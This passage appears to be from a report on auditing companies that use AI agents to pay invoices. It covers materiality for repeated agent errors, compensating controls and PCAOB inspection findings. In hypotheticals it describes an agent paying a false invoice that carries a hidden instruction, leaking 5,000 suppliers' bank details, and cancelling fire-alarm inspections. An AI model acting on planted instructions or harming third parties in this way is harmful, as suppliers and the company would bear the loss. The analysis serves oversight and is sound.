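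These percentages are calculated from an assumed miss rate of 10% and an assumed share of misses that the agent and auditor have in common, which falls from 90% at grade 0 to 5% at grade 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander based the 46% for grade 2 on Kohli's panel, which judged sentences rather than invoices. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. Under another reasonable reading of grade 3, the last result in the table falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. The 5.9% figure, which covers the first audit's easier faults, is also calculated from assumed values and could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%.

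The 0% depends on a different assumption, that an altered log or secret coordination leaves no trace in the vendor's records. If that is right, better auditors wouldn't help until the company got better records. The outside firm's audit, which used different AI, did better than the internal audit, which used the same model family, under every alternative Ghanem and Al-Bander tried. However, they did not test their model on real agents.

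The calculation leaves out the auditors' own testing, which makes ordinary audits look worse than they are. A person who checks a payment against the original documents shares no software with the agent, though both may struggle with the same confusing invoice. A fixed program that looks for repeated invoice numbers doesn't depend on a language model. Either check would probably do more to restore segregation of duties than a second agent would.

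The PCAOB already allows for companies that can't fully separate duties. A small company with too few accounting staff, for example, may use alternative controls, and its auditors evaluate whether those work. The invoice company is in a similar position because one agent does the work of a whole department. It could have someone outside the payments team do its regular check of randomly chosen payments, and let only a separate system with fixed rules add suppliers or change bank details. To make up for the missing separation, these controls would have to be precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

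## Materiality when an agent repeats the same error

The precision those controls need depends on how large a misstatement can get before it matters to readers of the accounts. Auditors set this threshold near the start of the audit, and it affects which processes they test and how seriously they take a faulty control. Their habits formed around errors that people make one at a time, but an agent can make the same small error thousands of times, always in the same direction.

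### Setting the threshold

Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors can't plan tests around that phrase, so AS 2105, one of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, requires them to turn it into a specified amount, taking into account the company's earnings and other relevant factors. They set a lower amount for a particular account if smaller errors there would influence investors, for instance because a director has a conflict of interest.

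One rule of thumb sets materiality at 5% of pre-tax income, which would be $2 million for the invoice company, with its pre-tax income of $40 million. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts such percentages only as a first step. It describes a company whose errors overstate net income by 4%. The company's managers and auditor consider the errors immaterial because they are below 5%. The SEC's staff reply that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small misstatement may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in the earnings trend, affects compliance with a loan agreement, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Auditors call these qualitative factors. The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a rule of the Commission.

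For individual accounts, auditors plan their work around tolerable misstatement, a figure smaller than materiality. The difference leaves room for errors in other accounts and for errors that nobody finds. AS 2105 specifies only that tolerable misstatement should be less than materiality. Suppose the auditors choose $1.4 million for supplier payments.

Auditors may also choose an amount below which errors are "clearly trivial" and don't need to be recorded. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, this amount has to be low enough that errors below it would not be material even in combination. If the auditors pick $40,000, a clerk's $120 typing mistake is clearly trivial. An agent's $120 mistake may not be, because the agent can repeat it, and 334 repetitions would total more than $40,000. The auditors therefore need to group the agent's errors by cause before deciding which ones to ignore.

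### One error, 16,667 times

Suppose the company's purchase orders already include delivery in the price. When a supplier's invoice shows delivery on a separate line, the agent adds it again and pays $1,320 instead of $1,200. The matching program allows price differences of up to 10%, so it passes the invoice. The error occurs on 4.17% of invoices, or about 16,667 a year.

Now compare clerks who make the same number of $120 errors, but independently of one another and equally often in each direction. Most of their errors cancel out. For *N* errors of size *a*, the standard deviation of the net misstatement is

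*a*√*N* = $120 × √16,667 ≈ $15,500.

In 95% of years, the clerks' net misstatement would be within about $30,000 of zero. The agent's errors are all overpayments, so they add up to 16,667 × $120, or $2 million, which equals the company's materiality. The agent's total is 129 times the clerks' standard deviation, even though the error rate and the size of each error are the same.

Real errors will usually fall between these extremes. An agent might misread several suppliers' layouts, overpaying some and underpaying others. Suppose the errors come from *k* causes of equal size, and all errors from one cause go in the same direction. Suppose also that each cause is equally likely to produce overpayments or underpayments, independently of the others. Each cause then contributes plus or minus *Na*/*k* to the net total, which has a standard deviation of *Na*/√*k*.

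| Separate causes | Errors from each cause | Standard deviation of the net misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16,667 | 1 | $15,500 |
| 100 | about 167 | $200,000 |
| 10 | about 1,667 | $632,000 |
| 1 | 16,667 | $2 million |

Even with 100 separate causes, the standard deviation is 13 times what it would be for independent errors.

Clerks' errors probably never cancelled out so well, because suppliers complain when a company underpays them and have less reason to mention an overpayment. Suppose clerks make $2 million of errors, split evenly between overpayments and underpayments, and the company corrects the 90% of underpayments and 10% of overpayments that suppliers report. That leaves $900,000 overpaid and $100,000 underpaid, a net error of $800,000 instead of roughly zero. If an agent makes the same $2 million of errors but always overpays, $1.8 million remains at the same reporting rates.

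An overpayment doesn't always cause a misstatement. If the company is entitled to a refund but records the full $1,320 as a cost, it understates its profit by $120. If it can't recover the money, the cost is real and the accounts may be correct, although the company has still lost $2 million. The calculation assumes that the company could claim refunds and hasn't recorded them.

A random sample of 300 invoices would contain 12 or 13 of these overpayments on average. If the auditors find 12, those errors total $1,440. But the PCAOB requires a best estimate of the total misstatement, which includes projecting the sample's results, and does not let auditors assume that any error is isolated. Twelve errors in 300 is 4%, which projects to 16,000 invoices and $1.92 million. That is slightly below materiality and well above the tolerable misstatement of $1.4 million. The sample is also consistent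 with a total misstatement anywhere from about $1 million to $3.3 million, so the auditors would need to test more invoices or persuade the company to correct its accounts.

Repeated errors are easier to correct. Once someone knows the cause, they can find the affected payments by searching for invoices with a separate delivery line, and the company can claim the money back. Nobody could write a search like that for thousands of unrelated typing mistakes. But someone has to find the first error, and a sample of 25 invoices has a 34% chance of containing none. With 60 invoices, the chance is 8%.

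### Small, routine processes

Under AS 2201, auditors don't have to test a control if its failure would not present a reasonable possibility of material misstatement. This lets them skip many small, routine processes. SEC staff similarly say that insignificant errors from systems and recurring processes generally don't breach a company's legal duty to keep accurate records, even though that duty applies to immaterial items.

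Suppose the company has five such processes, covering expenses such as staff claims and software subscriptions. Each pays out $500,000 a year and is run by a different clerk. Even if one clerk got everything wrong, the error would be only a quarter of materiality, and all five processes would be unlikely to fail completely in the same year. The company then gives all five to one agent, so a single fault could affect $2.5 million of payments. The rule about what to test hasn't changed, and auditors always had to consider combined errors, but they have lost their reason for thinking that a combined failure was unlikely.

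Auditors could deal with this by adding up everything one agent processes, across all departments, before excluding any of it. If the total is below tolerable misstatement, they can probably leave it out, since the PCAOB notes that a company generally can't overstate a balance by more than the recorded amount. Understatements can be larger, for example if the agent fails to enter bills at all. The recorded amount is also a poor guide if the agent's credential gives it access to the main bank account, because the agent could then pay out far more than the process normally handles.

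The SEC's staff say that a company need not spend heavily to correct trivial mistakes, but that failing to correct one is unlikely to be reasonable when the correction is cheap and quick. This counts against leaving an agent's small errors alone. Retraining a department of clerks to prevent a few $120 errors might not be worth the cost, but changing one line of an agent's instructions and testing the result often will be.

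### Errors that cancel out

Under the SEC's bulletin, companies and auditors should consider each misstatement separately before looking at the total. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same material amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading.

An agent could cause the same problem by recording $3 million of one division's costs under another. The company's total profit would be right, but one division would look $3 million more profitable than it is and the other $3 million less. This could easily matter to investors if the company has told them its future depends on one of those divisions. Similarly, if the agent overpays some suppliers by $2 million and underpays others by $2 million, the company has refunds to claim and debts to pay that it hasn't recorded.

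Netting is more defensible when thousands of small errors fall in the same line of the accounts, because if they add up to almost zero, that line is almost right. The control is still poor, because nothing in the process makes the errors cancel, and they may not cancel next year if the mix of suppliers changes. Net error is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the line is right, but gross error is a better measure of whether the controls work.

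Small errors can also accumulate from year to year. If the agent leaves $800,000 of refunds unrecorded each year and the company dismisses the amount as immaterial, the total reaches $2.4 million in the third year. For this reason, the PCAOB requires auditors to consider uncorrected errors from earlier years.

### Exposure and error history

Under AS 2201, auditors judge the severity of a control deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement, and by how large the misstatement could be. They don't need to put a number on the probability, and severity doesn't depend on whether a misstatement has occurred.

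Suppose one agent prepares payments for a person to release, and that person caught $300,000 of its mistakes last year. A second agent releases payments itself and has no known mistakes, but the only limit on what it can pay is a sentence in its prompt. The second agent has the more serious control deficiency, despite its better record. When auditors judge how large a misstatement could be, the PCAOB directs them to consider the total of the transactions exposed to the deficiency and the volume of activity, including expected future volume. The second agent pays out $480 million a year, or $2 million every day and a half. If it overpaid every invoice by $120, the errors would reach $2 million in about 15 days.

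An agent with access to money is not automatically a material weakness, because exposure determines only how large an error could be. Auditors must also find a deficiency in the controls and a reasonable possibility that it leads to a material misstatement. Good test results can reduce that possibility, at least for ordinary invoices like those in the sample. A limit set by the bank reduces the exposure, because it holds even if the agent ignores its prompt.

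AS 2201 also notes that in many cases a small misstatement is more likely than a large one. This is true of independent errors, whose net total tends to stay near zero, but it may not be true of an agent with one systematic fault. The misstatement is $2 million if the fault is there all year and zero if it is absent. Auditors who expect to see a few small errors before a large one may therefore get no warning.

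### Deficiencies that combine

Auditors also have to consider deficiencies together when they affect the same account, because several modest ones can add up to a material weakness. Suppose the auditors find three at the invoice company:

- The matching program allows a 10% price difference.
- The payables manager can edit the agent's prompt without anyone's approval.
- Staff compare suppliers' statements with the company's records, but ignore differences under $500 on any one invoice.

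Each deficiency looks tolerable if the other two controls are sound. A clerk who knew the orders would have noticed a second delivery charge, so the wide price tolerance did little harm. But now the manager can add "include delivery charges" to the prompt, the matching program will pass the extra $120, and the staff will ignore it when the supplier's statement arrives. Together the three deficiencies let through the whole $2 million. Auditors who graded each control separately could miss this, particularly as the PCAOB doesn't require them to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness.

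Under the standard, auditors also consider whether the deficiencies might prevent "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" from being satisfied that the company records its transactions properly. If so, the auditors treat this as an indicator of a material weakness. Most people would probably not let software pay their bills if its only spending limit were an instruction it might not follow.

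### How precise a compensating control must be

A compensating control, meaning one that offsets a deficiency in another control, has to be precise enough to catch a material misstatement. At the invoice company, the finance director compares each month's supplier payments with the budget and investigates any difference above 5%, or about $2 million on average monthly payments of $40 million. The agent's delivery error adds only about $167,000 a month, or 0.4%, so the director could perform every review perfectly and still miss the $2 million it adds over a year. Lowering the limit to 0.4% would not help much, because ordinary changes in purchasing would constantly exceed it.

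The quarterly check of 300 random payments is far more precise for this error. At the end of the first quarter, when the overpayments would total about $500,000, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. The company could then correct its accounts long before publishing them.

But the same check would be nearly useless against a single false invoice for $2.5 million, because it would have only a 0.3% chance of picking that invoice out of the quarter's 100,000. To stop such a payment, the company needs something like a bank rule that blocks large payments until a second person confirms them. The auditors therefore have to judge a compensating control by how well it catches the particular error it is meant to catch.

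A quarterly check can prevent a misstatement in the annual accounts even after the money has been paid out. If the agent overpaid every invoice by $120, it would have paid an extra $12 million by the time staff drew the sample. The company could record its claim for refunds correctly and still fail to collect them all.

### Harms that don't appear in the accounts

Suppose a supplier emails to ask which bank account the company has on file for it, and the agent replies by attaching the details of all 5,000 suppliers. No money moves, and the accounts stay correct. Or suppose the agent settles a dispute over a $3,000 invoice by cancelling the contract to inspect the fire alarms, and the accounts correctly show a $3,000 saving.

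Both events may be financially immaterial, because financial materiality concerns what investors need from the accounts. Other kinds of assurance have different users, who may want to know different things.

According to EY (2022), the users of SOC 2 reports are the vendor's customers and business partners. Auditors judge materiality against the vendor's own commitments, so if the vendor promised confidentiality but not accuracy, the leak could be material even if it caused no financial loss, while $2 million of overpayments might not be. The audit firm Linford & Co considers materiality separately for the system description, the design of the controls and their operation, so a description that omits the agent could be a material problem in itself.

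Outside the United States, the equivalent general standard is the IAASB's ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information. The version adopted by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 Revised* (2022), treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the intended users' decisions. Practitioners can consider how many people the subject matter affects, whether an error involves breaking the law, and the nature and number of deviations from a control. The standard gives no formula for weighing these factors. In one of its examples, an organisation complies with nine provisions of a law but breaks the tenth, and the practitioner has to judge whether it complied overall.

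The standard also limits materiality to the information that the report covers. If the invoice company commissions a report on the accuracy of payments, the practitioner does not consider the leak when reaching a conclusion. Materiality depends on the decisions of the report's users, so harm to a supplier whose bank details leaked counts only if it could affect those decisions, unless the engagement treats suppliers as users.

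*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The proposal starts from four kinds of harm that may affect users or third parties: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the developer's claims about each kind of risk and assess its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would also examine the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally.

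The table applies each approach to the invoice agent, although the last proposal is for developers and not for companies that merely use agents.

| Approach | $2 million of repeated overpayments | Leak of 5,000 suppliers' bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the accounts | Material | Material only through its effect on the accounts or disclosures |
| SOC 2 report on the vendor | Could be material if the vendor made a commitment about accuracy | Could be material if the vendor made a commitment about security or confidentiality |
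| ISAE 3000 report | Could be material if the report covers payments | Could be material if the report covers data protection |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Within scope as unintended behaviour | Within scope as unintended behaviour and an information security failure |

It is also difficult to set a threshold for harms like the leak. An auditor can add up overpayments of $120, but nobody can say how many leaked bank accounts are equivalent to $2 million. The AICPA's *Materiality considerations for attestation engagements* (2020) acknowledges that practitioners can't measure every subject in numbers, and gives fair labour practices as an example. A company can avoid some of the difficulty by writing a criterion with no tolerance for even a single breach, such as "The agent sends no supplier's bank details to anyone else".

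### Do the qualitative factors already cover this?

A financial auditor might reply that none of this requires a new idea of materiality, because the qualitative factors already cover small errors with serious consequences, including breaches of regulations and contracts. AS 2810 gives the example of an illegal payment that is small in itself but could lead to a material liability or loss of revenue.

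The reply works well for some agent errors. If $300,000 of overpayments pushes the company below the profit that its loan agreement requires, the auditors can treat the amount as material even though it is far below $2 million. It also works for a leak that is likely to bring a large fine, if the company fails to record or disclose the liability as accounting rules require.

The factors in the SEC's bulletin work less well if the company reports the leak to the regulator and correctly records the fine. They help auditors decide whether a misstatement matters, so they don't apply when the accounts contain none. The bulletin says it does not address whether events may be material to investors for non-financial reasons. The factors would not cover the cancelled fire inspections either, unless there was a fire and the company accounted for it wrongly.

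Even when the factors apply, they are more useful for evaluating an error auditors have already found than for finding one. Auditors must stay alert to qualitatively material errors, but according to AS 2105 it "ordinarily is not practical" to design procedures to detect misstatements that are material only for qualitative reasons. If auditors design their tests to find errors that could add up to $1.4 million, they will find an illegal $5,000 payment mostly by luck.

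Companies can also use qualitative arguments to play down large errors. Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality* describes SEC accountants' concerns about "little r" restatements, in which a company revises earlier figures in its next report because it considers the error immaterial to the accounts already published. These rose to about 76% of all restatements by 2020. The accountants thought some of the analyses behind them relied too heavily on qualitative factors and seemed biased towards finding the error immaterial. A company whose agent has overpaid suppliers by $2 million might similarly argue that the error was unintentional, affected no trend and came from a routine process. Auditors should be sceptical if the company mentions only the factors that favour it.

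The qualitative factors cover many of an agent's small financial errors, but not harms that leave the accounts correct. A company can't reasonably expect an audit of its accounts to cover every such harm, and if it wants assurance about leaks or unsafe actions, it needs a separate engagement with its own criteria. Agents may still make some qualitative tests more practical than they were in 2010, when the PCAOB adopted AS 2105. Auditors could never have read every letter the clerks sent, but they can search a year of the agent's outgoing email for bank account numbers in an afternoon if the mail gateway kept a complete copy.

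## Documented failures of audits and of agents in audited firms

In the United States, PCAOB inspectors review the files of completed audits to check whether auditors followed the rules on reliance and materiality. Their latest reports on KPMG and BDO describe 18 audits in which the evidence was inadequate. None of the descriptions mentions an AI agent. But in several of these audits, the auditors used one piece of work as evidence for another without checking that the first was good enough. This mistake is easier to make when an AI agent is involved.

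### How often inspectors find an unsupported opinion

The most serious findings go into Part I.A of an inspection report. In these cases, the inspectors believe the audit firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it, though the opinion may still have been right.

In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share with a Part I.A finding:

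| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) puts the share of inspected audits with findings at 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. BDO had findings in 10 of 29 audits, or 34%. The PCAOB inspects auditors of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and its inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

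Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so these aren't failure rates for audits in general. For the 2024 inspections, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the expected failure rate at 37% for audits chosen by risk and 19% for audits chosen at random. A year earlier the two rates were almost equal, at 40% and 39%, so inspectors aren't always good at predicting which audits have problems.

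The numbers for a single firm are too small to support strong conclusions about its ordinary audits. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random, and all eight audits with Part I.A findings were among the 48. But a firm with serious deficiencies in 22% of its audits would still have a 5% chance of having none in 12 randomly chosen audits.

### Whether the improvement is real

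The Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% in one year is surprisingly large. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School, 2026), a sceptical commentary, calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% and puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

The commentator suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review any that remain. The four reports on the 2024 inspections all had the same date, but those on the 2025 inspections were dated from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean that some firms had contested their findings. This process is private, and the commentator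 admits that the explanation is speculative.

Leniency by inspectors doesn't fit the other figures especially well. Leniency towards the four largest firms wouldn't explain why the rate at other US firms with more than 100 clients fell even further, from 52% to 18%. If inspectors had gone easier on everyone, the rate for non-US members of global networks should probably have fallen too, but it rose slightly. But the PCAOB doesn't inspect the same non-US firms every year, so that comparison is weak.

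Better auditing is the other obvious explanation. PCAOB staff attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 partly to more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the organisation was still working out the causes of the 2025 improvement. The odds of 1 in 14,000 make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether audits got better, inspections got easier or inspectors changed which audits they consider risky. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

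A company's audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit) can find out more than the public can by asking its auditors whether the draft inspection report contained findings missing from the final one. The commentator points out that the PCAOB allows firms to answer.

### Findings about IT, vendors and other auditors

The descriptions of the 18 audits allow only a rough count of failures for each kind of reliance, because inspectors don't publish separate rates. Four of the 18 involved automated controls, automated calculations or the general controls around IT systems. In four of BDO's ten audits, BDO or a specialist used information produced by the audited company that nobody on the audit had tested for accuracy or completeness.

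Reliance on vendors' SOC reports rarely appears in these findings. For each firm, the PCAOB lists the auditing standards cited in Part I.A over three years of inspections, and AS 2601, the standard on service organizations, is on neither list. Inspectors may have cited AS 2201 for some problems with SOC reports, since it has its own requirements for using them. It is also possible that auditors use SOC reports well, or that inspectors seldom review that part of an audit.

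Problems with the use of other audit firms' work appear mainly in Part I.B, which covers rule breaches that didn't leave the audit opinion unsupported. In four of 48 audits, KPMG had not obtained written confirmation that other auditors met the independence and ethics rules. In one of six audits, BDO had kept no document showing what a second outside auditor was supposed to examine. Most of the audits covered financial years ending in 2024, so these may be early difficulties with the stricter rules on component auditors. But a lead auditor who has no record of what another firm agreed to examine can't easily tell whether anyone examined the rest.

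Two other findings concern what KPMG told clients and investors. In five of 61 audits, the firm told the audit committee in writing that it had identified no significant deficiencies in the company's controls. Auditors don't have to look for such deficiencies, so the statement is not evidence that there were none. In one of 58 audits, KPMG's published report described procedures that the firm had not performed.

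The staff update on the 2024 inspections gives examples of other failures without saying how common each one was:

- One audit team tested controls partway through the year and then did nothing, not even ask questions, to find out whether they still worked at year-end.
- Another used internal auditors' tests of risky controls without evaluating whether it had a reasonable basis for doing so.
- A component auditor failed to identify and test appropriate controls for assertions that the lead auditor's instructions had singled out as important.
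- One team found evidence that contradicted its initial risk assessment and left the assessment as it was.

The last example resembles the habit of keeping last year's risk ratings, but that habit can't explain everything. Seven of the 18 audits at KPMG and BDO were the firm's first audit of that company, so the firm had no previous-year file of its own to repeat.

### A wrong valuation that got through review

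BDO audited a healthcare company that planned to sell several parts of its business. The company is unnamed because the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it inspects. BDO gave separate opinions on the company's accounts and its internal control, and investors could rely on both.

Companies must compare what they expect to receive for assets they plan to sell, after selling costs, with the assets' book value, and record a loss if they expect to receive less. According to the PCAOB (2026) inspection report on BDO, this company wrongly valued some assets at less than zero, recorded losses larger than the book value of what it was selling, or both. For example, a business with a book value of $10 million can't lose $12 million of book value.

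The company's control to prevent this was a staff review of the valuations. BDO tested the control but did not notice that the reviewers had failed to check the valuations properly against accounting rules. It also missed the accounting errors.

After the inspection, the company concluded that its accounts contained a material misstatement, restated them, and reported a material weakness. BDO reissued its report on the accounts and changed its opinion on internal control to adverse. The PCAOB classified both original opinions as incorrect.

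This is the only one of the 18 cases in which the inspection led to a restatement. The same problem might have occurred with an agent, for example if the agent had prepared the valuations and a manager had approved them without checking the method. An auditor who tested only whether the manager had approved each valuation would have missed the error with or without an agent.

### An automated control that depended on an untested one

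KPMG's audit of an industrial company is the closest case to the invoice company's. The industrial company used an IT system to process purchases of long-lived assets, such as machinery. KPMG gave an opinion on the company's internal control, relying partly on a test of an automated control over purchases.

That control used data from the IT system, so KPMG also needed evidence that the company properly tested and approved changes to the system. KPMG selected a control over those changes but did not evaluate what the person performing it did to check that the changes had been tested and approved. The inspectors concluded that this made KPMG's test of the automated control insufficient too.

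KPMG needed evidence that the company's change control worked before it could rely on the automated control, and it did not have that evidence. The change control may still have worked perfectly. The PCAOB did not report that anyone had made a harmful change or that the accounts were wrong.

KPMG made a related mistake at a communications company, where automated controls moved data on customers' usage in and out of a system. The firm tested the data but not how the controls were configured or programmed, and did no other work that would have shown whether the controls operated effectively.

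An auditor could easily repeat the first mistake with the invoice company's agent. The company's records might show that a manager approved all 25 changes to the agent's prompt. If the manager only read the new wording and didn't run any invoices through the agent before approving it, the auditor would have evidence that the changes were approved, but not that they were tested.

### Revenue data from systems with known weaknesses

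BDO audited the accounts of a communications company that calculated some of its revenue from records of customer activity, which several IT systems processed. BDO relied on these records to test the revenue, and investors relied in turn on BDO's opinion on the accounts.

The company had already reported material weaknesses in the general controls over those systems. BDO could still have used the records if it had checked them another way, such as against a reliable outside source. According to the PCAOB, BDO did not do enough to establish that the records were accurate, even though it had rated the revenue as a significant risk.

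The inspection did not lead to a restatement. But if the records were wrong, the reported revenue and the evidence BDO used to test it could have contained the same errors and therefore matched.

The same circularity could arise at the invoice company if auditors compared payments listed in the agent's log with entries the agent had made in the ledger. The two would match even if the agent had paid the wrong supplier. BDO at least had a warning, because its client had disclosed the weaknesses. A company that hasn't examined who can change its agent may not know of any weaknesses to disclose.

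### A test that made the sample too small

Another BDO client, a financial company, made loans and had to credit each repayment to the right loan. BDO gave opinions on the company's accounts and internal control. Part of the evidence came from a control in which the company's staff reviewed loan data, and BDO relied on this control when deciding how many loans to check itself.

BDO did not test the part of the review that covered the accuracy of certain loan data, or another review of the mathematical logic behind the automated loan calculations. The inspectors found that its sample of loans was too small because its reliance on the first of these controls was unjustified.

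Because the test was incomplete, BDO knew less about the control than it thought. BDO had also relied on the control to justify checking fewer loans, so the incomplete test weakened that evidence too. The PCAOB did not report that the loan balances were wrong.

At the invoice company, auditors might check 60 payments instead of the planned 300 because the matching program passed its test. But the program is no longer a reliable safeguard once an agent chooses the purchase orders, so the auditors would be doing fewer checks when they needed to do more.

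### A control tested after the year had ended

KPMG audited a financial company that held certain assets for its customers. Using the assets required passwords stored on mobile devices. This was KPMG's first audit of the company, and it had identified a risk of fraud. Its opinions covered both the accounts and the controls at year-end, and customers as well as investors had reason to care whether the company could still access the assets.

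To test this, KPMG looked at how the company used the devices to start and approve transactions after year-end. Those transactions could support a conclusion about year-end only if the controls had stayed the same and the company already had the devices and passwords by then. KPMG did not check either condition, and it tested no controls against the loss or misuse of the devices.

The PCAOB found the evidence insufficient for both audits. It did not report that any assets had gone missing.

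When auditors apply a test's conclusion to another date, it is usually a later one. KPMG applied this conclusion to an earlier date, which required the same evidence that nothing relevant had changed in between. If auditors run 300 trial invoices through the invoice company's agent in February, they are testing February's version. If the vendor replaced the model in January, even a perfect result would be little evidence of how the agent worked on 31 December.

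### An internal review that was never finished

A lender rated the risk of each of its commercial loans and used the ratings to estimate how much it might lose. Every year an internal team independently reviewed a sample of the ratings. The audit committee approved the team's plan for which lending units to cover and monitored the results.

KPMG tested these controls as part of its audit of the lender's internal control, and investors relied on its opinion. But the internal team had not finished reviewing all the units in the plan, and KPMG did not evaluate what this meant for the controls. The PCAOB cited KPMG for not properly testing whether the controls had operated effectively. It did not report any error in the estimated losses.

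Even if the team's completed reviews were excellent, they provided no direct evidence about the loans it hadn't reached. Those loans might have been riskier than the ones it reviewed if, for instance, the team had put off the most difficult units.

The invoice company could have this problem in its quarterly check of 300 randomly chosen payments. Suppose staff check 240 before the deadline, find no errors and leave 60 because the documents are hard to find. The 240 are not a random sample, because payments with hard-to-find documents are probably more likely to be wrong. The auditors should have someone check the other 60 before drawing a conclusion about the agent. If 12 of those are wrong, the error rate for the whole sample is 4% rather than zero.

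### Why agents don't appear in these findings

The inspection findings include no documented agent failures, partly because inspection reports come out long after the financial years they cover. Inspectors spent 2025 reviewing audits of financial years that mostly ended in 2024, and the PCAOB published the reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. If the invoice company's agent goes live in October 2026, auditors will sign their opinion on that year in early 2027. On the same schedule, inspectors would review the audit later in 2027 and publish their findings in mid-2028.

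Inspectors may also choose to examine areas other than payments to suppliers. Of the 64 KPMG audits, they examined revenue in 43 and inventory in 20, and supplier payments were not among the five areas they reviewed most often. They do pick some routine areas to see how auditors handle them, and in 2024 they found deficiencies in 10% of these less usual areas, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses.

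The PCAOB has a team of inspectors who look into emerging risks, and in 2024 one of the team's topics was how auditors assess a company's use of AI. In 2025, the team's main topics at KPMG were work sent to offshore service centres, audits led by another firm, cash flow statements, segment reporting and supplier financing, but not AI.

Even when inspectors choose the right audit, they have no direct access to the company's managers, books or records, and can see only the auditors' file and what the company has published. If the file describes invoice processing as an ordinary automated control, inspectors may find nothing in it that contradicts that description. They could criticise the auditors for testing the control badly and still not learn that an agent was processing the invoices.

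### When an agent incident would show that an audit was wrong

Suppose the invoice company's agent pays a false invoice for $2.5 million and newspapers report it. Readers will ask why the auditors didn't prevent it. To judge whether the audit was at fault, someone would need to know when the payment happened, how the company recorded it, what the auditors had concluded and what evidence they had.

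If the agent made the payment in February, the payment alone doesn't contradict an opinion that controls were effective on 31 December, because the company might have changed the agent in January. But if an investigation found that the agent had been equally easy to deceive in December, and that no other control would have caught a payment this large, the opinion was probably wrong.

If the payment took place during the audited year, the accounts could still be right, because the company may have discovered the fraud before year-end and recorded the loss correctly. It may even have discovered the fraud through a working control, such as comparing suppliers' statements with the ledger. If the company instead recorded the payment as an ordinary purchase of equipment that doesn't exist, the accounts would contain a material misstatement, and a clean opinion on them would be wrong.

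Auditors can do careful work and still give a wrong opinion, because an audit gives only reasonable assurance and they will occasionally miss a well-hidden fraud. Their work is deficient if they sign without enough evidence, for example because they tested the matching program but never asked who chose the purchase orders.

The same applies to certificates and vendors' reports. If the false invoice contained a hidden instruction and the vendor held a SOC 2 report on access controls, the incident wouldn't contradict that report. It would contradict it if the vendor had promised to block such instructions and the service auditor had concluded that it did. Readers therefore have no basis for blaming the auditor if an account of an agent incident mentions only that the company "was audited" or "was certified".

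### What the audit failures can show

The 18 audits show that large, well-resourced firms sometimes fail to check whether they can rely on a control or a set of data. The steps they skipped were often basic, such as finding out what a reviewer did or whether a review was complete. Auditors who skip these steps with familiar systems may well skip them with agents too.

Inspection findings don't show how often skipping an audit step leads to wrong accounts. One of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The deficiency rate was 13%, so about 40 of those audits had a Part I.A finding, and roughly one in 40 deficient audits had missed an error that required a restatement. The true share is probably higher, because inspectors review only parts of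 each audit and can't examine the company's books. Inspections of KPMG's audits in 2023 and 2024 also led two companies to correct smaller errors in later filings.

The one-in-40 rate may not hold for clients that use agents, because most of the 40 clients probably had controls that worked, or people who caught mistakes that the controls missed. In the purchases case, KPMG's incomplete test did no harm if the company managed changes to its system well. A company that has replaced its clerks with an agent has fewer people to catch mistakes, and may have changed the agent several times in the year. The same omission by its auditors therefore seems more likely to hide a real error, although no inspection results yet test this.

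The 18 audits are also not a representative sample, because inspectors mostly chose audits that looked risky and the PCAOB describes only those in which they found problems. Since the companies are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether errors emerged later. Readers can't tell from these cases which kinds of reliance are most dangerous, because the reports don't describe audits in which auditors relied on the same kinds of evidence properly.

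To find out whether agents make audits less reliable, inspectors would have to choose audits before knowing their outcomes, some at companies where agents handle important transactions and some at similar companies without them. If the usual deficiency rate is 23% and agents raise it to 33%, a study would need a little over 300 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The PCAOB reviewed 780 audits in 2025, so it could make a comparison of this size if it can identify enough companies that use agents this way.

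## Assurance schemes written for agents

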